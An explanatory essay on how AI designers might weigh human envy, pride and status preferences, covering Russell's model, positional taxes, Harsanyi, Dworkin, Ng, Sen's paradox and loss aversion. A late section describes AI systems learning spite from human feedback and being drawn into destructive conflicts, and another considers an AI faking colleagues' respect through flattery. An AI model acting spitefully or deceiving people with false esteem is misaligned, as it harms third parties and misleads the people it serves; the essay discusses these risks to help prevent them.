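If Alice and Bob are equally status-minded, envy and pride cancel in the total. Suppose neither cares about the other, S is 0.5 for both, and their own welfare is 60 and 40. Alice's lead of 20 adds 10 to her utility and takes 10 from Bob's, so they have 70 and 30, which still add up to 100. The same holds for larger groups if everyone compares themselves with the group average, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. A designer who thinks people are roughly equally status-minded could therefore leave rank out and reach the same decisions as if it were counted in full.

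If Alice and Bob are not alike, the more status-minded one counts for more. If neither cares about the other's welfare, and S is 0.5 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, the weights are 1.4 on Alice's welfare and 0.6 on Bob's. Bob's weight is lower only because he cares less about being ahead, yet the robot would take up to 2.3 units of welfare from him to give Alice one.

Kindness can have a similar effect. If Bob has a caring factor of 0.4 and neither of them feels envy or pride, the weights are 1.4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so the robot favours Alice, who is selfish. Russell accepts that this may look grossly unfair, but observes that in the model Bob would be at peace with the outcome, as parents are when they give things up for a newborn daughter. If Bob loses out because Alice is envious, he has no similar reason to accept it.

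### How much of this depends on the scale

The weights of 1.4 and 0.6 are less precise than they look, because the earlier formula for the degree of positionality, θ, describes the same preferences on a different scale. Without caring, θ = S / (1 + S), so Alice's θ is one third and Bob's is about 0.09. Adding their utilities on this scale gives weights of 0.91 for Alice and 0.67 for Bob. The robot would still favour Alice, but it would take no more than about 1.4 units from Bob to give her one.

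The two formulas put people's utilities on a common scale in different ways. Russell's counts a unit of welfare that both people gain as worth 1 to each of them, while the other counts a unit that one person gains alone as worth 1 to that person. Alice and Bob would make the same choices under either formula, so observing their choices can't show which is right. Surveys like those described earlier can estimate θ, but the designer has to choose the scale.

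*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for summing utilities. He proved that, under certain conditions, a rational and impartial choice must maximize a weighted sum of utilities, but the theorem does not supply the weights.

### When only the person below feels envy

Russell calls the formula "somewhat oversimplified", and one simplification matters a good deal here. When Alice is ahead of Bob, the gap in the envy term is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises her utility. Her envy therefore makes her happier when she is ahead, which is really pride. It seems more natural to let only the lower person feel envy and only the higher person feel pride. If everyone has the same coefficients, the sum is then

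total = combined own welfare + (pride − envy) × gap

Suppose two people have own welfare of 60 and 40. For each unit of the gap between them, the lower person loses 0.3 to envy and the higher person gains 0.1 from pride. The gap is 20, so the lower person loses 6, the higher person gains 2, and the total is 96. If they had 50 each, the total would be 100. If the two coefficients were swapped, the unequal total would be 104.

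| Own welfare | Total if envy is 0.3 and pride 0.1 | Total if envy is 0.1 and pride 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 96 | 104 |
| 50 each | 100 | 100 |
| 47 each | 94 | 94 |

When envy is stronger than pride, the total is the levelling score from the school example, with a weight β of 0.2 on the gap, whether or not the designer values equality. When pride is stronger, the total rises as the gap widens. If the system can divide 100 units of welfare in any way, it gets the highest total, 120, by giving everything to one person.

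The last row of the table shows a case where levelling loses some of what it takes. Moving from 60 and 40 to 47 each takes 13 units from the higher person but gives the lower person only 7. The other 6 are lost, perhaps in administration or because people work less. The total is then 94, below the 96 that the unequal state scores even when envy is strong. In this example, levelling is worthwhile only if it loses less than 4 units, which means that more than two thirds of what the system takes must reach the lower person.

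With these coefficients, the system would never make the higher person worse off just to close the gap. Removing one unit of their welfare directly lowers the sum by 1, while the reduction in net envy raises it by only 0.2. Closing the gap this way would raise the sum only if envy exceeded pride by more than 1 per unit.

The evidence on whether envy or pride is stronger supports only a little levelling. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimated an average ratio of 1.55 between upward and downward comparisons. If pride is 0.1, that ratio makes envy 0.155 and the total for the unequal state 98.9. Levelling would then raise the total only if it used up less than 1.1 units. The ratio is so uncertain that the true limit could easily be zero.

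A designer who scales this up to a city also has to adjust the envy penalty for population, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Among 100 people there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose 50 of them have welfare of 60 and 50 have 40. Their own welfare adds up to 5,000, but the gaps across all pairs add up to 50,000. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 10,000, twice their combined welfare, just because there are more people to compare. Dividing the penalty by 99, the number of other people each person could envy, reduces it to about 101. Without some adjustment of this kind, a system could recommend levelling in a large city and inequality in a village, even if the residents of both had identical feelings.

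### Taxing positional spending

So far the gap has been in welfare, but people can't see each other's welfare. Russell notes that envy and pride usually attach to visible things such as possessions. If Bob works extra evenings to buy a better car, Alice sees the car but not the extra work. She may then work extra evenings to buy a better car herself. If she does, they are level again, and both have better cars but are more tired.

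The economist Robert Frank bases a policy argument on such cases. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) argues that these cases set individual welfare against social welfare, because people care about relative consumption more in some domains than in others. A critical review in Mises Daily illustrates the argument with houses. People want bigger houses than their neighbours and the neighbours keep up, so everyone spends more without getting ahead. The money and time come from things people compare less, such as leisure.

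Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to tax it, so that people pay for the harm they cause. The simplest version of the formula, which Thomas Aronsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman derived, is

marginal tax rate = average degree of positionality

The marginal rate is the tax rate on the last pound earned. Suppose the average degree of positionality is 0.4 and a worker in a town of 1,000 people earns and spends another £100. Average spending rises by 10p, and each resident loses the equivalent of 0.4 × 10p, or 4p, because their spending is now slightly lower relative to the average. Together they lose £40, which is the amount a 40% marginal rate charges the worker.

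The formula assumes that the government has no other use for the tax, such as helping the poor. The average describes few of the people Akay and colleagues surveyed, but it is enough for the formula, because the tax charges for the combined loss.

If the average lies between 0.39 and 0.64, as those survey answers imply, the tax rate does too. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *When the Joneses' consumption hurts*, similarly conclude that plausible levels of concern imply substantially higher marginal income tax rates than conventional models do. But many European workers already face marginal rates of 40% or more once social contributions are included, so the formula doesn't necessarily support an increase.

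It also leaves out comparisons of leisure, which *Conspicuous Leisure* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2009) adds. Someone who works longer lowers average leisure, which improves everyone else's relative position in leisure. This benefit offsets part of the harm from the worker's spending, so the tax should be lower.

Suppose the degree of positionality is 0.4 for consumption and 0.25 for leisure, and that concern about relative leisure doesn't vary with wages. The reduction for a worker on the average wage is then 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.2, which lowers the tax rate from 40% to 20%. The reduction is larger for lower-paid workers because they have to give up more leisure to earn the same amount, so the rate is zero for someone on half the average wage and 30% for someone on twice the average. If people cared equally about relative leisure and relative consumption, the worker on the average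 wage would pay no corrective tax, which fits Frank's point that the damage comes from differences in positionality between domains.

In *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends Upon Relative Income* (1976), Boskin and Sheshinski consider a government that also redistributes income. They assume that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and that taxes discourage people from investing in education. On one set of assumptions about skills and the cost of education, a government that maximizes total utility should set a marginal tax rate of 35% if nobody cares about relative consumption. The rate rises to 46% when half the benefit of extra consumption is relative, and to 64% when five sixths of it is.

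By comparison, a government that cares only about the worst-off person raised its tax rate only from 44% to 49% under the same assumptions. When people cared very strongly about relative position, average consumption was 24% lower under the government that added up everyone's utility. The poorest people also had less to live on, but they were closer to everyone else, and in the total this gain outweighed the lost consumption. A designer who puts a large θ into an AI system's total could get the same result without intending it.

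Most of these calculations depend on people's motives as well as how strong those motives are. *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2023) compared people who dislike gaps between themselves and others with people who want society as a whole to be more equal. Either preference could raise the best tax rates substantially, but the two had very different implications for how to set them. This is another reason for a survey to offer an equal option, as Mageli's did.

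The tax is most relevant to AI systems that serve one person at a time, such as a chatbot that helps a user do better than other job applicants. The chatbot doesn't count the other applicants' losses, whereas a system that adds up the preferences of everyone affected already does. If θ is 0.4, the equivalent of the tax would be to count only 60% of the user's gain.

### Objections to the tax

Frank proposes a steep tax on consumption instead of income. An article published by FEPS, a European think tank, describes how it would work. Households would report their income and savings, and the government would tax the difference. A household that earns £80,000 and saves £20,000 would pay tax on £60,000, with higher rates for those who spend more. The article uses weddings as an example. Couples want theirs to be special, and as the rich spend more, everyone else has to spend more for their weddings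 to seem special. If all couples cut back, their weddings would presumably be just as memorable.

One objection is that a free society shouldn't tax people for making others envious. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank accepts John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, but argues that many positional externalities qualify as harm because they impose tangible economic costs as well as bad feelings. A family that doesn't care about status may still have to pay more for a house near a good school when other families bid up the price. This argument is good for schools but weaker for watches, because it is hard to find any harm to others besides the bad feelings.

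Another objection is that luxuries may later become necessities. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, accuse Frank of promising a free lunch. They draw on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over time. The first handheld mobile phones cost about $4,000 in the early 1980s, and the people who bought them, some no doubt for status, helped pay for the cheaper phones that followed.

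The objection has force against a tax on everything the rich buy, because no tax office can tell which luxuries will later become cheap, as the mobile phone did. It has less force against a tax on weddings, since lavish weddings have not made other weddings cheaper. Supporters can also reply that the rich would invest some of what they no longer spend. An article in Cornell Alumni Magazine argues that shifting spending from consumption to investment would make productivity and incomes rise faster, and puts the total gain from the tax at several trillion dollars a year. That figure depends on the strong assumption that spending would fall all the way down the income scale once the rich cut back.

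Critics have also questioned the evidence. Frank once argued that firms' fairly flat pay scales showed how much people care about relative position, since the best workers seemed to accept less than they were worth in exchange for ranking at the top. The Cato Institute observes that top managers' pay has since risen far above that of the managers below them, and complains that Frank kept his conclusion anyway. This weakens one argument for strong positional concern, but it doesn't affect the surveys or the experiment with University of California employees, which measured the concern in other ways.

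A more practical difficulty is that the tax falls on all consumption, including things that nobody compares. A household would pay the same rate on dental treatment as on a sports car. An AI system that allocates particular goods could in principle apply a separate θ to each, but each θ would need its own measurement.

### More than one ladder

Goetz's argument and the three-person example both assume that everyone cares about the same ranking, but people may care about different ones. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each value first place at 2, second at 1 and last at 0, as before, but Ann cares only about cooking, Ben only about chess and Cara only about the piano. If each is the best of the three at the thing they care about, the total is 6 instead of 3.

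Critics reply that society has a general ranking, based on something like income, that people can't simply opt out of. That would defeat the argument completely only if people cared about nothing else. If Ann, Ben and Cara divide their concern equally between the general ranking and their own pursuits, the total is 4.5, so other rankings can help even when people don't entirely escape the general one.

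A more serious problem is that status depends on what other people think, and in the example nobody but Ann cares about cooking. If the value of first place is proportional to the number of people who care about it, each winner gets only two thirds of a unit. The total is then 2, less than with one ladder that all three follow. Extra ladders therefore help people who take pride in being good at something more than people who want recognition, unless others can admire a pursuit without wanting to compete in it. Such admiration is common, for example among concertgoers who don't play the violin.

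Even with many rankings, a lot of people may be in the middle of all of them. Only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth of any ranking, so it takes at least ten rankings for everyone to be in the top tenth of something. If talents for different things are unrelated, ten rankings would put 65% of people in the top tenth of at least one, and it would take 22 to reach 90%. In practice, some people are good at many things, so it would take more rankings to reach these percentages. But people also tend to lose interest in activities they are bad at, so they are more likely to care about the ones where they do well.

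Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' analysis of global survey data suggests that income is still a measure of status that most people share, though less so where civic engagement is high. Status therefore seems less zero-sum than Goetz's argument assumes, but nobody knows by how much.

An allocating system can make some use of this. The city could spend part of its grant on a music centre at Ward and leave Hill ahead in science. Families who valued music and families who valued science could then both feel that they had the better school. The plan would fail if all the parents cared only about which school sends more pupils to university.

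The zero-sum assumption also fails for group status, with less welcome results. Russell mentions the theory that people's self-esteem depends partly on the standing of the groups they belong to, from football supporters to nations. Suppose 70 people in a town support one club and 30 support another, and each gains 1 when their club is ahead. The total gain is 70 if the first club leads and 30 if the second does. This hardly matters in football, but the same arithmetic applies to ethnic groups, and a system that only added up preferences would have a reason to keep the larger group on top.

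## Deciding which status preferences count

If a system adds up every preference, it may keep the larger of two rival groups on top just because its members enjoy being there. A designer can prevent this by leaving some preferences out of the sum, however strong they are, but it is hard to find a rule that leaves out the right ones.

Some status preferences are excluded before any moral question comes up, because they rest on mistakes. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi includes in the sum only people's true preferences, not the ones they show in their behaviour. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, retells a newspaper story about a man in Tianjin whose preference would probably have failed this test.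 He earned little more than 600 yuan a month and bought a mobile phone for over 9,000, with no business use for it. To afford it, he went half-hungry for more than four months and borrowed from relatives. He then cycled between friends' houses showing it off until he fainted.

Full information doesn't always remove envy, though. Someone may know exactly how a neighbour got rich, think it over calmly, and still want the neighbour to lose the money.

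### The goodwill argument

Harsanyi excludes Ann's wish to hurt Ben, along with all "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He starts from utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most total utility. In his view, utilitarian duties come from goodwill and sympathy towards other people. Goodwill towards Ann might oblige someone to help her find a job, but it can't oblige them to help her hurt Ben. Her other preferences still count in full.

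This is more consistent than it seems with Harsanyi's other principle, that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. Revenge might be good for Ann by that test, but nobody else would have a reason to help her get it.

The argument is convincing about sadism. Envy is a harder case because it hurts the person who feels it. If Ben suffers whenever he sees Ann's new car, goodwill towards Ben seems to include wanting him to suffer less. That wouldn't justify damaging the car, but it might justify a local newspaper's decision to stop printing a list of the town's highest earners. Harsanyi puts envy next to sadism and doesn't discuss the difference. In a footnote, he praises the German philosopher Leonard Nelson for proposing that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests, regrets that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy, and leaves the problem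 for another occasion.

Harsanyi did not think that caring about status was suspect in itself. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* lists social status and other people's respect among the things people really want, along with money and success.

### Preferences about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the line differently in a 1976 New York Review of Books essay about law school admissions. In 1945 the University of Texas refused a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved its law school for whites. Dworkin wanted to explain why segregation would be unjustified even if white Texans wanted it so strongly that it satisfied more preferences overall than integration would.

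A personal preference is about the goods and opportunities a person gets for himself, and an external preference is about those that other people get. A white applicant who favours segregation because it improves his own chances has a personal preference, while one who favours it out of contempt for black people has an external preference. If a system counts external preferences, people's chances depend on what others think of them. If enough healthy people want scarce medicine to go to white patients, a black patient who needs it more will go without.

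Dworkin also excludes kindly external preferences. Suppose 40 people want a swimming pool and 45 want a theatre. Another 10 would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 50 to 45. Dworkin calls this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own. That is debatable, since the sum includes each admirer's preference only once. But the theatregoers can complain that they lost because 10 people who would use neither building think more highly of swimmers.

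Under this rule, a majority's wish to keep its ethnic group dominant doesn't count, however large the majority, because it is about what the minority gets.

Preferences with mixed motives are harder to judge. Dworkin considers a white student who wants only white classmates. The preference seems personal because it concerns the student's own company, but it often depends on contempt for black people, and Dworkin thought no practical test could separate the two motives. San Francisco's school lists present the same problem because they don't show whether parents wanted a school for its teaching or for its other pupils.

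Dworkin holds that a utilitarian argument for a policy that harms a despised group is unfair unless the same harm would have been justified if nobody had despised them. A designer can apply this test by running the decision twice, with and without the status preferences. The grant went to Hill when its families reported that losing their lead would set them back 6 points. Without that report it goes to Ward, so the decision depends on the Hill families' wish to stay ahead.

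In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Michael Winger objected that welfare programmes and charity depend on external preferences too. Dworkin's essay contains part of a reply. Poor people's own preferences for food and housing are personal and count in full, and Dworkin accepts arguments that a more equal society is better "even if its citizens prefer inequality". But a quarter of the Americans in Mageli's survey chose the society where everyone had the same income. If they chose it for other people's sake, Dworkin's rule discards their preference along with the wish to be on top. A city that wanted to equalise incomes would have to defend the policy on its merits and couldn't use those people's votes to justify it.

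### Felt and unfelt concern

Ng thinks that excluding every preference about others goes too far. Ng counts the "minding effect", where other people's fortunes affect how happy someone is, but leaves out the "concerning effect", where someone wants things for others beyond any difference it makes to their own happiness.

To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines that the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everybody else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion and gives everybody else a pleasant life. You will forget your choice at once, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Most people would press B, even though A would make them happier.

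Ng uses an arithmetical example to argue for leaving such concern out. In it, person 1 cares only about their own happiness, while person 2's utility is their own happiness plus half of person 1's.

| Option | Happiness of person 1 | Happiness of person 2 | Total happiness | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Total utility favours y, but only because it counts person 1's happiness one and a half times. Person 2 would end up with 2 units instead of 7 because they are kind. Adding up happiness instead of utility avoids this, and it also removes the penalty for Bob's kindness in Russell's model.

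Grief, however, should count. Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope she survives, because her death would cause more suffering. A mother's sorrow at her child's death is about somebody else's fate, but Ng finds it absurd to disregard her sorrow for that reason.

Ng writes mainly about kindness, but the distinction also applies to ill will. Suppose a new conservatory would make Ann 5 units happier and Ben 2 units less happy, because he would envy her. Ben also wants her not to have it out of ill will, regardless of how it would affect his own happiness, and this adds 4 units to the value he puts on stopping her.

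| What the system counts | Ben lives next door | Three neighbours like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Every preference | −1 | −13 |
| Felt envy only | 3 | −1 |
| No envy | 5 | 5 |

Ng's rule lets Ann build if Ben is her only neighbour and stops her if there are three of him. Harsanyi's lets her build either way. (Ng's own word for happiness is "welfare", but it includes the pain of envy, so it is broader than own welfare.)

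Ng can partly avoid this problem, because he sets aside practical difficulties and side effects and accepts that these may require a government to disregard many preferences about others, even when they affect happiness. One predictable side effect is that people will have less reason to get over their envy if they learn that it can stop others from building conservatories.

### The liberal paradox

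Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can always both let people decide their own affairs and follow what everybody wants, so combining the two is not an alternative that works in every case. "Paretian" refers to the principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

Sen's example, which Econlib retells, concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, derives the contradiction in three steps:

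1. Whether Prude reads the book is Prude's business, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

Every option loses to another because the men have what the chapter calls nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's outcomes. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and there would be no conflict. But ignoring their nosy preferences also means denying them a change that both want.

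The same problem can arise with status goods, such as the towers of San Gimignano. Two families, the Rossis and the Bianchis, would each most like to have the only tower. Their next choice is no towers, then two towers, and last a tower only for the other family. If the Rossis may decide whether to have a tower, "only Rossi" beats "no towers". If the Bianchis may then decide the same for themselves, "two towers" beats "only Rossi". But both families prefer "no towers" to "two towers", so the options again form a cycle.

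Ignoring the nosy preferences works well in this case. A tower built purely for show costs money and adds nothing to the family's own welfare, so the remaining preferences all favour no towers. Both families prefer that to the two towers they would get if left alone. Excluding nosy preferences can therefore deprive people of something they all want, as it does with the book, or prevent a race that leaves them all worse off, as it does with the towers.

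However, excluding all nosy preferences would be reckless. Stanford's examples include not wanting others to see bomb-making instructions and wanting others to be treated fairly. A defender of exclusion can reply that bombs matter because of the people they would kill, whose wish to stay alive is personal and counts fully. That reply works if the system counts the potential victims' preferences, but a chatbot trained on ratings from people who will never meet those victims may not.

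### Reasons to be careful with envy and pride

Russell cites Harsanyi's argument with approval and thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against malice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such malice in experiments with money-burning games, in which people are willing to make others worse off at a cost to themselves, and not as punishment for breaking a norm. Russell also retells the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of meeting a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

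Russell hesitates more over envy and pride. One reason is that envy is hard to distinguish from weak caring, as the formula for Alice and Bob shows. Money-burning games don't settle the matter, because someone whose caring and envy cancel out would pay neither to help nor to hurt the other person.

Comparing how people behave when they are ahead and when they are behind may partly solve this problem. Suppose Alice feels envy when Bob is ahead but never feels pride. She will be kinder to him while he has less than she does, and the drop in her kindness when he overtakes her measures her envy. If she also feels pride when she is ahead, the drop measures only the difference between her envy and her pride. A system could learn something this way, but only if it observed the same person in both positions.

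Russell's other worry is that envy and pride, especially in their positive forms of admiration for others and self-respect, may be essential to self-esteem. If so, a system that ignored them could harm people without counting the harm. The platinum card study is mildly reassuring here, because raising people's self-esteem seemed to reduce their demand for the card. That suggests self-esteem can come from other sources, though not necessarily for everyone.

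Another reason for care is that people who look envious may be complaining of injustice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes envy from resentment. For Rawls, people who resent having less blame unjust institutions or somebody's wrongdoing, and they must be prepared to say what the injustice is. Harsanyi included resentment in his list of antisocial preferences. He probably meant ill will, but a system that applied the list literally would exclude complaints of injustice along with malice.

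Suppose Ward's parents are angry because the city has paid for Hill's laboratories for decades and never for theirs. The city should find out whether their complaint is justified and, if so, change how it spends its money. Adding their anger to the sum would be a poor response, because stronger feelings don't make a complaint more valid.

Rawls also thinks envy is excusable when the gaps between people are so large and visible that they wound the self-respect of those at the bottom, who can't reasonably be expected to feel otherwise. He still leaves envy out when choosing principles of justice, and only afterwards asks whether a society run on those principles would produce enough excusable envy to undermine it. A designer could likewise leave envy out of the score and then check whether the results humiliate anybody.

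Finally, much envy involves no ill will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers who define envy say it includes distress at lacking something a rival has and a desire to have it. They disagree about whether the envious person must also want the rival not to have it. The goodwill argument applies only to that last wish. A mother whose son didn't get into Hill may envy the families who did without wishing their children any harm.

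Because seats are limited, her wish can come true only if another child misses out, but she would be just as pleased if Hill had room for both children. Someone who wants to be first does need others to finish behind them, though they can want to run faster than a rival without wanting the rival to trip.

### Four cases

The arguments agree about ordinary ambition and part ways over feelings.

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Ng |
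|---|---|---|---|
| A place at the better school | Counts | Counts, except for any wish about who else gets in | Counts as far as it brings happiness |
| The respect of colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts as far as it brings happiness |
| Pain at a neighbour's wealth | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Pleasure in a rival's failure | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Wanting a good school place is uncontroversial, but the wish that Hill should stay ahead of Ward is more doubtful. Dworkin's rule excludes this wish because it is an external preference. Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences doesn't mention pride, and a family may enjoy being ahead without bearing Ward any malice, so the goodwill argument doesn't settle whether the wish should count.

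The desire for colleagues' respect, which otherwise seems equally harmless, raises a problem when an AI can fake that respect. Phil Goetz considered an AI that gives everyone the feeling of high status. Ng holds that only happiness ultimately matters, which implies that falsely convincing every surgeon in a hospital that the others admire them would do them good, side effects aside. Harsanyi replies that people want actual respect and would not settle for an illusion, even one they could never detect. Designers have good reason to side with Harsanyi here, because a chatbot can produce flattery much more easily than respect.

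A surgeon's wish for respect is a personal preference, but colleagues' opinion that the surgeon deserves the best operating slots is an external one. A scheduling system should count the surgeon's wish and give the colleagues' opinion no weight as a preference. It can still use that opinion as evidence of the surgeon's skill, which matters to patients.

Pain at a neighbour's wealth is often mixed with other losses. If rich newcomers push up the rent, the higher rent is an ordinary loss and belongs in the sum under every rule. If the neighbour got rich through fraud, the complaint should go to the authorities. Harsanyi and Ng disagree only about what remains, which may be wounded self-respect or plain envy.

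Pleasure in a rival's failure can also have mixed motives, since the failure may free up a promotion that the person wants for good reasons. Pleasure in the failure itself is the worst case for Ng's view. The Bangladeshi farmer's satisfaction would be much smaller than his neighbour's grief, but the combined pleasure of a large audience can exceed one victim's suffering. If a humiliating video reduces its victim's happiness by 50 units and gives 1,000 viewers 0.1 units each, total happiness rises by 50 units, and a recommendation system that maximized total happiness would show the video. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's rules both avoid this result.

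### Spite learned from human feedback

A model might learn spite from status preferences, which gives designers a separate reason to filter them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate what others want for its own sake, at least in some conditions. It argues that spiteful AI systems would be more likely to get into destructive conflicts. Suppose each side loses 10 units in a fight. A system that gains half a unit for every unit its opponent loses has a net loss of only 5, so it has less reason to settle.

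One way AI systems could become spiteful, according to the group, is by learning from human data. People often retaliate even when it does them no good. In economic games they take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again, and negotiators tend to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. If developers train a model to imitate such people, or to produce what they prefer, a spiteful objective would fit the data well. The group suggests filtering the feedback and telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in situations that involve several parties. It also proposes not selecting models by their performance relative to one another, because that would directly reward harming competitors.

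Russell seems to say the opposite, that well-designed machines won't behave like the people they observe, even if those people are "sadistic demons". Both claims can be right because they concern different designs. Russell's machine treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want and doesn't copy it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings shape the model's own behaviour, so its behaviour is much less separate from theirs. Russell's machine also needs a rule about which preferences count, or it will help sadistic people get what they want.

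The case for filtering is still theoretical, and the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges its limits. Developers would need tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment, which can deter bad behaviour. It is unclear whether they could influence the goals of a system whose training had otherwise failed. An AI might also get worse deals if others see it as less spiteful. The group still thinks reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, and it names excessive concern for honour or status as a related risk.

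This reason holds even for a designer who agrees with Ng. A system can consider Ben's pain when choosing an outcome without being rewarded in training for envy on his behalf. The filter should therefore remove ratings that reward an answer for hurting a third party, but keep novels about jealousy and sensible advice for people who feel it.

### A rule for deciding

A designer can combine these arguments as follows.

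1. Correct mistakes. Drop a preference that the person would give up after learning what the thing costs and what it brings.
2. Ask whether the person would be content if others had the good too. If so, count the preference in full, even when there isn't enough to go round.
3. If the person objects to how others got ahead, investigate the objection and put right any unfairness. The strength of the anger adds nothing to the score.
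4. Give no weight to a wish that someone else should have less, or to enjoyment of their losses.
5. Let the pain of being behind affect how the system operates, but not how much anyone receives. The city could fund Ward and choose not to publish a league table.
6. Where motives are mixed, run the decision again without the suspect preferences. If the result changes, look for a justification that doesn't depend on them.

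The fifth step is a compromise between Harsanyi and Ng. Goodwill towards both Ann and Ben allows a system to spare Ben some envy if this takes nothing from Ann, but not to block her conservatory because of his envy, however many neighbours share that envy.

It is unclear how the rule applies to a desire for esteem that is partly comparative. A surgeon may want to be good, to be admired, and to be admired more than any colleague. Only the last wish fails the second step, and the surgeon may not be able to tell how much of their ambition comes from it.

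Wounded self-respect is also a hard case. Ward's families may feel it after decades of being behind, and Hill's may feel it after losing the lead. Rawls's account makes Ward's families easier to excuse, but the pain could be just as real at Hill, and the fifth step treats both groups alike.

The rule is hardest to apply to ratings of language models, because nobody asks raters for their reasons. A rater who prefers the sharper of two replies to a boastful colleague may admire its wit or enjoy the colleague's humiliation, but the recorded choice is the same either way.

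## Deciding how much extra weight losses deserve

The status preferences that pass this filter still need weights. Suppose Hill's families would lose esteem worth 3 points if Ward overtook their school, and Ward's families would gain the same amount. Leaving the split grant aside, the total score is 14 if Hill gets the money and 19 + 3 − 3λ if Ward does, where λ is the weight on losses. Ward wins if λ is below about 2.67. Some published averages are above that number and others below it, depending on how researchers calculate them, so the city can't just look up λ. It also has to decide whether λ describes how much people suffer from losses or only how hard they try to avoid them.

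### The value function

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. Standard economics assumes that people judge an option by how well off it would leave them. In prospect theory they judge it by the change from a reference point, and a value function turns each change into a subjective value. With the numbers Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the function is

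value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 is λ. Gaining £100 is worth about 58 and losing £100 costs about 129, so a person with these values would refuse to toss a coin for £100. They would only accept the bet if the prize rose to about £251. (The full theory also adjusts probabilities, which matters little for an even bet.)

Only a choice that involves both a possible gain and a possible loss can reveal λ. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and doesn't affect which is best.

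In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended loss aversion to choices that involve no risk. An experiment the year before had found that people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay only about $3. Hill's lead is more like the mug than a coin toss, because the school's families already have it.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit a person loses counts slightly less than the one before. This has an odd effect when a system adds up many people's losses: one person losing 10 units counts as −17, while ten people losing 1 unit each count as −22.5, so the system would favor putting the whole loss on one person. An exponent above 1 would reverse this, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites estimates of 0.975 from a set of 50 lotteries, along with a meta-analysis in which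 24% of the estimates for losses were 1 or higher. A designer would do better to set the exponent to 1 and decide separately how losses should be shared.

### How large λ is

The famous estimate that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains came from 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who made hypothetical choices between lotteries. Economists still use it in simulations. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides a better-supported figure. It pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102.

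That narrow interval describes the average, and individual estimates vary far more. In an earlier version by Brown and colleagues (2021), the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.34 to 2.38, and the full range was 0.04 to 23.46. The estimates also depended heavily on how a study summarized its participants. In the 85 cases that reported both a mean and a median λ across participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few extremely loss-averse people pull the mean up. The city would give the grant to Hill if it used 3.47 and to Ward if it used 1.71.

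A good reason to prefer the median is that the mean depends on which way the ratio is expressed. Someone with a λ of 2 and someone with a λ of 0.5 should cancel out, but their average λ is 1.25, so losses would seem to matter more. If researchers had instead measured the weight of gains relative to losses, the same two people would again average 1.25, and gains would seem to matter more.

Including unpublished studies might lower the figure a little. Brown and colleagues found that working papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, although the difference could be due to chance. A more basic limitation for anyone interested in status is that 83% of the studies used money.

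### The dispute about small bets

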